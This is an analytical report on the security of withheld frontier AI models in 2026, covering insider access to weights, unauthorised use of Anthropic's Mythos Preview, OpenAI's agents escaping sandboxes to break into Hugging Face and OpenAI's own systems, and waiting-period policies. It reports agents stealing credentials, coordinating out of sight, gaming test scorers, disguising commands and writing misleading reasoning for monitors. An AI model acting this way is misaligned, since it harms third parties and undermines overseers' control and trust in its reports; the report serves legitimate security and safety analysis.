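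The definition dates from 14 May 2025, when Anthropic amended a footnote in its scaling policy. According to the company's record of changes, the policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working for a foreign government. The amended footnote excluded everyone who had standing access or could request access, whatever their motive. The ASL-3 report repeated this wording later that month, and the 2026 risk update uses almost the same definition.

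The change matters because these people could most easily steal the weights. Anthropic does not promise that ASL-3 will stop them, whereas RAND's similarly named SL3 is supposed to stop insiders. Someone acting alone would still need a colleague's approval and have to get terabytes of data past the egress limits, but Anthropic does not claim that these obstacles would be enough.

The footnote concerns Anthropic's own employees. It is less clear whether it also applies to the staff of a cloud company that hosts the model, who may administer the servers without working for Anthropic. The ASL-3 report requires such partners to have equivalent security, including protection against their own insiders.

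Anthropic's reason for the exclusions has changed. In 2025 it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the excluded attackers' ability to do harm. It was mainly worried then that a model might help people with basic scientific training make weapons, and states already have weapons scientists. That argument is much less convincing for a model that finds unknown flaws in major operating systems, which any intelligence service would want. By April 2026 the company was giving a more practical reason, that keeping out states and sophisticated insiders would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

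An engineer who only queries Mythos Preview, and cannot request more access, is within scope. More people fall outside that scope as more research and maintenance require access to the model's weights.

### Unauthorised users in April

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE, the group used that person's credentials and located the model with the help of details from a data breach at Mercor, a recruiting and training start-up for the AI industry.

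The evidence for this is good. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic at first confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. The Next Web reported that the company had seen no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's core systems.

The group could query the model, but none of these reports suggests that it copied any weights. Anthropic could end this access by closing an account, whereas it could not recall a stolen copy. Still, the company had withheld Mythos Preview to keep its hacking skills away from strangers, and anyone who can query the model can use those skills. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group gave the model harmless tasks, and it reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that nobody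 would notice it. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, thought that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that each addition to the group made a leak more likely. That may be true, but these users got in through a contractor that tested models, so the same thing could have happened if Anthropic had had no partners. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access. He offered no proof, though an intelligence service should be able to do what a few forum members did.

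*Fortune* was the first to report that Mythos Preview existed, after a security lapse left details of the model in a publicly accessible database.

### Finding faults at the price of exposure

Anthropic admits it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff. It thinks the risk turned out to be manageable but calls the surprise "a concerning precedent". If Anthropic had kept the model with the small testing group, far fewer agents would have searched its systems for credentials, but it would probably have found these behaviors much later, perhaps only after customers were using a similar model.

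Part of this conflict is avoidable. The faults appeared because staff gave agents long, varied jobs with real tools while monitors read the results. Staff did not need access to the model's weights for any of this.

Exposure from agents is harder to avoid, because testing whether an agent will take credentials it shouldn't have means putting it somewhere with credentials to take. Testers can use fake ones, but a capable model may recognise the test. In about 29 per cent of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour review for future models, with trial runs beforehand and more tests inside the agent tools its staff use.

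On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models were running without cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which the company had described in earlier system cards.

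US Representative Greg Casar then asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container. In a letter of 2 September, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that the company's reply had not addressed the question.

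## OpenAI's unreleased models and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. The Hugging Face break-in happened during evaluation, which looks like the safest way to use a withheld model because few people need access and the agents should stay in a sandbox.

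An agent's commands run in a sandbox, but the model itself normally runs on separate inference servers. An agent that takes over its sandbox would therefore still have to find a way through the network to a system that holds its weights.

### The models under test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards to measure their maximum capability.

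According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents behind most of the break-in ran on Internal Model 1, a research model that the company never intended to release. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale that OpenAI sells to customers. OpenAI's first statement in July had described Internal Model 1 as "pre-release". The difference matters because a company that saves its strictest checks for the weeks before release would never apply them to a model it doesn't plan to release.

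A third model, also not intended for release, was involved in the later events inside OpenAI. It came from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next model, but its final stages of training were different. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate incident, in which OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

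Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used Internal Model 1, but the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models, so the number of staff was a poor measure of activity on the network.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The trouble began during training on 12 May, two months before the break-in. An agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note asking for it on a server that supplied software packages to many sandboxes. Other agents began leaving notes there too, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team noticed both problems at about that time, but OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the importance of the message board in early July.

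On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator access to the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test. The staff on call decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on that decision. On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity made the server unavailable. OpenAI then revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, agents had internet access again and a new message board.

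On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected the company's own credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. They also altered some private code, but the change never reached a released product. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). A human attacker might have given up after so many failures, but the agents could keep trying.

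Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, and it announced the finding on 21 July.

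### What the agents were trying to do

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis and warned that these agents were often unreliable.

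METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated on the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal an answer key.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the hacking. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about that check. OpenAI had not included it in its version of the test, so the attack did not improve their scores.

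OpenAI's figures also link the agents' behaviour to impossible tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the agents behaved worst when they had such a task and plenty of time to reason about it. Some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI offers its customers. The test therefore pushed the models harder than ordinary use would.

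Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. One hesitated over running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the board. The agents had no good reason to treat that message as permission.

The misbehaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. In training, an agent assigned to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the hidden original and was rewarded for it. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI agents, as saying that cheating across many kinds of test is more worrying than cheating in one. If he is right, a company that isolates only its hacking tests would still be exposed to this risk.

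METR's investigation stopped at 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigation did not cover the break-in at OpenAI itself, so the evidence about it comes from the company.

### Inside OpenAI on 19 July

On 19 July, agents got into OpenAI's research systems in two separate incidents. In one, they escaped their test environment and moved through connected systems. In the other, agents running on the model from the Astra family gained administrator access to a research cluster, the linked computers that supported the sandboxes.

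Agents read 956 secrets, the passwords and keys that programs use to get into other systems. Some were credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents also changed the company's cloud network, which may have opened part of the test infrastructure to traffic from the internet.

*AI #195*, a November newsletter by Mowshowitz (2026), includes a more specific account from OpenAI. According to that account, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. Grading code shows how a test is scored, so taking it would fit the motive METR found in the earlier attack.

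None of these accounts says that agents reached any model's weights. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or on how its products worked, but it did not expressly rule out access to weights in either of its August documents. The cluster supported sandboxes, which don't need to hold weights, but agents with 956 secrets may have been able to reach other systems.

The response was slow compared with how quickly a model's weights can be copied. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, a thief with access to the weights and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could have copied the hypothetical two-terabyte model twelve times.

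### How a test could help a human thief

No source reports that a human thief exploited these events. The danger is inferred from what the agents did and left behind.

On 13 July, agents stole a key that let them create administrator credentials for the package server. They sent the key to an outside site and left key material on the server, where anyone who could reach that part of the server could read it without logging in. Six days later, agents running on a different model found this material and used it to regain administrator access. A human intruder on the same network could presumably have done the same without the skill needed to steal the key. How close that would bring an intruder to stealing the model weights depends on how well the company separates its tests from the systems that hold the weights.

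An intruder might also have been able to recruit the agents. Hundreds of them were already sharing credentials and accepting tasks from strangers on the message board. If an intruder had posted there, many might have treated the post as another agent's. They would then have been working for the intruder inside the company's network and at its expense.

A third danger is that tests make real intruders harder to recognise. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders correctly traced suspicious activity to an evaluation and let the evaluation continue. If a company's agents often probe its network, staff may assume that the agents caused the next alarm too, which would help an intruder who didn't even know about the agents.

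The records of a test may be unreliable too. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately saw. These statements are hard to reconcile fully. An investigator looking for a theft would need records that no agent could alter.

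### Tests had less monitoring than office work

Testers have a good reason to remove a model's refusals, but that reason doesn't justify running the model without monitoring. A second model can read an agent's reasoning and raise an alarm without making the agent less capable.

Before July, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run those monitors on the ExploitGym tests. An agent helping an engineer with routine code was therefore more likely to be monitored than one assigned to hack software.

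OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this behaviour after learning what happened. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff on call let the test run.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand and considered it sound. The agents found weaknesses that its tests had missed, much as Anthropic's staff had found faults in Mythos Preview that the company's 24-hour review missed. OpenAI learned something valuable from the evaluation, but ran it on a network connected to real systems.

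### Tests run by outside companies

Contractors also add risk, and those that run evaluations can make the same mistakes as developers. Misconfigured tests at Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, gave models from several developers internet access. The three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July had a similar cause.

An outside company can host a test of a model without holding the model's weights. The company provides the sandbox and the software that the agent has to attack, while the model stays on its developer's servers. The agent's commands go to the testing company, and the results go back to the developer. If the testing company leaves the sandbox connected to the internet, the agent may break into a stranger's computer, but this does not give the testing company a copy of the model.

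A thief who broke into such a testing company might steal its credentials and use them to query the model, as the forum members did with Mythos Preview. To steal the weights, the thief would still have to break into the developer's systems, unless the developer had sent the company a copy. That copy would need protection as strong as the developer's own.

### OpenAI's response and the lawsuit

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and began rebuilding the systems that agents had broken into. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving Internal Model 1's family and locked down the weights. It then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. The delay suggests that OpenAI initially lacked a complete list of the versions it was running, which a company needs to protect every copy.

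The company moved the affected versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the keys that protected them. These steps leave fewer places from which someone could steal the weights, but they also make it harder for researchers to study the model and find out why it misbehaved.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also introduced more isolated sandboxes and tighter control of access to weights. It now requires staff to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity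 if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. Under that rule, the staff on call in June might have had to stop the test.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

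## Unreleased models in mathematics and AI research

OpenAI kept using unreleased models after the July break-in. On 5 September, agents running on one of them resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to an OpenAI account that Willison quotes. OpenAI published results on hundreds more problems in October. In November, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

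These results are the clearest public evidence of what a developer gains from a withheld model, and the model seems to have needed little access to the company's systems to produce them. Developers also use such models for AI research, where the gains are much harder to measure and the model needs far more access.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is a formula closely related to the prime numbers. It equals zero at infinitely many points, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of them, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one straight line. If he was right, the number of primes below any number is always close to a known estimate.

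An unreleased Claude model made progress on the problem in August 2026. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the points lie on the line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 per cent. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model worked in two Claude Code sessions, trying 650 ideas that failed before it coordinated about 60 subagents. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the result, while a colleague, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on a version that a computer could check.

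Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the full conjecture, but Alpöge released one on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Alpöge's timeline, which runs from 6 October to 16 November. It starts with an argument that OpenAI had just announced, presumably the work of OpenAI's own unreleased model. Alpöge, Anthropic's mathematician, could build on that argument without access to the model.

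Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago for function fields, where polynomials replace whole numbers. One method, due to Sergei Stepanov, is to build a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every point you want to count. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so the degree limits the number of points. The method uses differentiation to ensure this repetition, known as multiplicity, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

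Alpöge took two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work towards a situation where they might apply to whole numbers. Claude then proposed a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which partly substitutes for multiplicity. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain has about √X links. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

For the work in this account, Alpöge needed only to query the model, not to read or copy its weights. Claude also needed a computer on which to write and test its proof. The account covers one mathematician's work with the model, not that of anyone else who may have run it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) calls the model an unreleased "research" version of Claude.

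### Checking a proof without the model

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the check, so outsiders do not have to trust Anthropic, Alpöge or Claude.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the proof was certified within a day. Dozens of people compiled the files. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's main mathematical library, which experts had already vetted. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The checkers used an exported copy that couldn't run any code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

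Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check on the university's servers. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, independently written checker found no errors. Rubinstein (2026) also published the scripts in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* so that others could repeat the work.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. Rubinstein wrote the guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, so that work doesn't need the withheld model either.

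The published files are also too small to conceal a stolen model. If a line averages 50 bytes, 17 million lines come to 850 megabytes, less than 1 per cent of the 100 gigabytes a year that RAND's suggested egress limit would allow for the hypothetical two-terabyte model. A thief who replaced every line with weights would need nearly 600 such proofs to carry out even the 4-bit version.

A mathematical result can be dangerous to publish even if the model that produced it is withheld. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes work on lattice cryptography, the basis of several newer encryption methods. If a model found a way to break a widely used encryption method, any attacker could use a proof published for others to check.

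### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. The full solutions therefore cover about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those the model tried.

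Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this would cost between $100 and $1,000.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of people who operated the model. It could have been very few, since one person with a script can send 4,000 prompts in a day. Choosing the problems and preparing 722 manuscripts probably took more people, but there is no reason any of them would have needed the weights.

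The manuscripts were less reliable than the Riemann proof. OpenAI withdrew three of them the day after releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). Fourteen others needed repairs. According to Leech and colleagues, 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, though by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Checking the rest means reading them line by line, which is slow but requires only the manuscript.

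Outsiders can't check how OpenAI got the results. The company published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with summaries of the model's reasoning, so mathematicians can be certain of a theorem without knowing how much human help the model had. OpenAI said it was working to release the model, which would let mathematicians try it themselves. Astra had found the ten earlier results while still unreleased, using about $2,000 worth of tokens, the word fragments a model writes in. OpenAI released it soon afterward, in early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

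Some projects used far more computing power. The agents that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, over 4,000 times as many as Claude needed for its August result on the zeta function. At four bytes a token, they produced about 520 gigabytes of text, slightly larger than the 4-bit version of the two-terabyte model. Nearly all of that text could stay on OpenAI's network, because only the proof had to leave.

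Using more tokens does not necessarily require more people. In September, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A team of agents wrote it in just under two weeks, using about six billion tokens from what Anthropic calls a general-purpose internal research model. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes dozens of agents working under one researcher. Such a team still needs monitoring, given what OpenAI's agents did in July once they could message each other.

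Ideas can leak even when the group is kept small, and securing the model's weights can't prevent that. OpenAI started work on Navier–Stokes on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later connected to work by Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster.

### Mythos Preview and the pace of AI research

Results in AI research rarely come with proof that they are correct. A new training method may work in a small experiment and fail in a large one, and running the large one can take a lot of computing power. Even when a new model is clearly better, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from using the previous model in the research.

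Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview against the threshold for automated AI research in its scaling policy. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up progress, roughly by compressing two years of it into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview met neither condition, but was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

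Anthropic surveyed only 18 people about the model's strengths and limitations. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Another four gave it a 50 per cent chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't have those discussions this time.

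Respondents said the model was weak at managing vague, week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, checking its own work and judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

Anthropic gave three examples of such failures. In the first, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting code to a different type of chip and caught four errors in the result. A request to triple-check it turned up four more bugs, including a function the model had invented. In the second, a user asked whether Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model correctly answered yes, then answered no with equal confidence. It did not run the quick test that settled the question until the user asked.

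The third example is the most worrying for research. After making some code faster, the model ran about 160 more experiments, many on identical code, to get a faster measurement by chance. It recorded an unusually fast run as a new best. If a researcher did this with a training method, the company might spend a lot of computing power on an improvement that didn't exist.

Staff nevertheless estimated that the model made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be without AI, though their estimates varied widely. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by a factor of less than two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that the productivity gain would have to be about ten times larger to double the pace.

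These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose that overall progress grows as a fixed power *k* of the researchers' output:

progress = output^k

If progress is proportional to output raised to the power *k*, and doubling progress requires a fortyfold gain in output, then 40^k = 2 and *k* is about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic published only the upper limit of two, and the relationship may not be a simple power. The comparison with no AI also overstates the company's gain from Mythos Preview, since without it staff would still have had Claude Opus 4.6.

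Anthropic's record of its models' abilities bends upward at Mythos Preview. Abilities improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after the bend as before, depending on where the company split the record. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the bend to human research done without significant help from AI. Outsiders can't easily judge this because Anthropic kept the details secret, though it gave more of them to external reviewers. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, so the bend isn't evidence of what Mythos Preview itself contributed.

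Staff also made several early claims that the model had produced a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution was real but smaller than or different from what people had first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Outside testers saw more promise in the model. They gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. They estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. But the task was unusually easy to check, like a proof, and the testers also noted that the model judged its own ideas poorly.

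Anthropic published these findings in April. In November, unnamed sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, with rapid advances in several fields, including AI research. If so, the estimates for Mythos Preview may be out of date, but Mills gives no figures for how much the newer models speed up research.

### Why AI research needs wider access

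Anthropic's examples of Mythos Preview's failures show how much access AI research requires. The model read private code for the company's chips, checked the progress of a training run and ran hundreds of experiments. To automate more of this work, a company has to connect its agents to its training code, its data and the clusters where it trains new models, whereas a mathematician's agents can work on an isolated machine with Lean installed.

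A company also has more reason to let many people use the model for AI research than for mathematics. One mathematician with query access can produce a famous proof, and giving the model to a thousand colleagues doesn't make that proof more valuable. In AI research, the gain depends on how many researchers have the model. If only a tenth of them have it and each becomes four times as productive, total output rises by a factor of 1.3 and, by the rough formula above, progress speeds up by about 5 per cent. If all of them have it, progress speeds up by about 30 per cent. The gap would be smaller in practice, because researchers without the withheld model would use an older one, but a company in a close race might still care about it.

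A stolen model would also be more useful to a thief for AI research than for mathematics. Anyone can download the Riemann proof, but a company keeps its improvements in AI training secret, so a rival that wants the same help with its research has to build a comparable model or steal one. If it stole the weights, it could run as many copies as its chips allow and use them to develop its next model.

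Stolen weights would be less useful without the developer's data, code and computing power. But a rival state may have plenty of chips, and an intruder who got in through a research agent's account might also be able to take the code and data.

Anthropic used a general-purpose model for Fermat's Last Theorem, and anyone who stole it could use it for any task, including AI research. A company can't avoid this risk by giving its mathematicians and AI researchers different models if both jobs need its best one. A published proof may also attract thieves. According to Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued after the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. If he is right, the proof also showed potential thieves that Anthropic had a model worth stealing for AI research.

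## Anthropic's waiting period and training delay of November 2026

On 24 November, four days after the Riemann proof, Mills reported a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to keep future frontier models, the most capable they can build, for internal use only. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. More than two dozen sources told Mills about the debate.

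The sources worried mainly about control. They said the unreleased models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. These are reasons to be wary of internal use as well as release, because a model that can mislead its monitors can do so while working for the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills much the same: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

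A model kept for internal use could still be stolen, because staff and agents would go on using it and its weights would stay on the same servers. A thief would also have more reason to steal it. Outsiders had to wait two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon, but they would have no lawful way to use a model that was never released. Some people want the companies to withhold their best models and sell products for business, science and mathematics instead. If those products ran on a withheld model, the company would still need many of the servers and copies that a released model requires.

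### What Anthropic announced

Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive listed voluntary measures and outlined a law. The most expensive measure was probably a delay to pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic moved the start for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

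Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect its weights better and do more work on alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because it had found that its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. Eadicicco (2026) reported this pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is easy to confuse with the six-week training delay. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, for example, Johnson (2026) applies the six weeks to the release. In the passage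 that Johnson quotes, Amodei ties the release pause to better classifiers and gives no date.

In the same passage, Amodei mentions, without naming it, a frontier model that Anthropic had held back from full internal use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that existing products were unaffected and that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment and related work.

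### What the 14-day wait covers

Finally, Anthropic adopted a waiting period as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that for 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable.

Under this wording, the rule restricts only the use of the new model to build its successor. The new model can't design a training method for the successor, write the code for the successor's training run or generate the examples it learns from. But safety researchers can study and retrain the new model from the first day, and evaluators can test it for dangerous abilities. An engineer can use it to fix the billing system, and a mathematician can use it to work on a conjecture. Staff can also keep using older models to build the successor.

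Some work is hard to classify. Amodei says AI companies have for years used models to speed up the mathematical operations on their chips and to write code for filtering data, uses he calls "mundane and unremarkable". But both can help improve the next model, so Anthropic presumably could not use the new model for them during the waiting period. Faster code for the inference servers is a harder case, because it makes the product cheaper to run but also speeds up experiments. Anthropic will have to decide such cases itself, though its embedded outside evaluators may be able to question its decisions.

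The effect of the waiting period also depends on when it starts. Anthropic's staff used earlier snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview before the final one was ready. If the 14 days begin only when training ends, staff might use a nearly finished snapshot to help develop the next model before the wait begins.

Earlier in November, a researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong as annawang (2026) made a stricter proposal that deals with this problem, in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each snapshot, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights without revealing them. Nobody could then use that snapshot for anything except safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The number might start at 10 and rise to 90.

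Under annawang's rule, the engineer with the billing system would also have to wait, but the developer could keep training the snapshot in the meantime. annawang chose not to block training because developers might respond by submitting fewer snapshots for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named snapshot, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

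### The legal version

Amodei wants a law to impose a longer wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could extend substantially. During the wait, the law would forbid using frontier models with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. He sees the wait as a way to separate the routine help that AI already gives from a future in which models build their own successors without any human understanding or intervention.

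Anthropic's wait is at most a quarter as long. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. Amodei responds that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

Besides the waiting period, the legal outline would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

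### What the measures do about theft

The training delay is the only one of these measures that removes a target for theft, because no new weights will exist until pretraining starts in January. Anthropic will then be saving snapshots again. The weights of its existing models, including the one behind the Riemann proof, need protection throughout.

The lasting benefit of the delay depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks. In the earlier illustration, 100 people with access to the weights created a 9.5 per cent risk of insider theft each year. If Anthropic used the delay to halve each person's chance of stealing the weights, perhaps by making copying harder, the annual risk would fall to 4.9 per cent for as long as the model was worth stealing. If it changed nothing, the 9.5 per cent annual risk would start six weeks later.

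Six weeks is probably long enough to close unused accounts, search for stray copies and require more approvals. Rebuilding a data centre's network around hardware egress limits would probably take much longer. The leading companies were still struggling to meet RAND's SL3 in December, so the simpler improvements could help considerably against criminals and insiders, though they are unlikely to stop a determined state.

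A delay could also leave states with less to steal. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing AI development across the United States would leave Chinese companies with worse models and algorithms to steal, and less capable models to distil (that is, to imitate by training on their answers). But Anthropic's researchers kept working in November and could go on improving the company's algorithms, which a spy could steal without waiting for a new model. Slower progress would also mean that any model already stolen took longer to become obsolete.

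Anthropic continues to use finished models internally during the pause in releases. It doesn't have to put copies of a new model on enough servers for millions of customers, and outsiders can't distil the model because they have no way to query it. However, a withheld model may be more attractive to a thief.

Holding a model back from full internal use reduces exposure more directly, because fewer staff and agents work with it. How much it helps depends on whom Anthropic excluded. Keeping out a thousand engineers who only send queries might reduce the risk of theft less than keeping out ten administrators.

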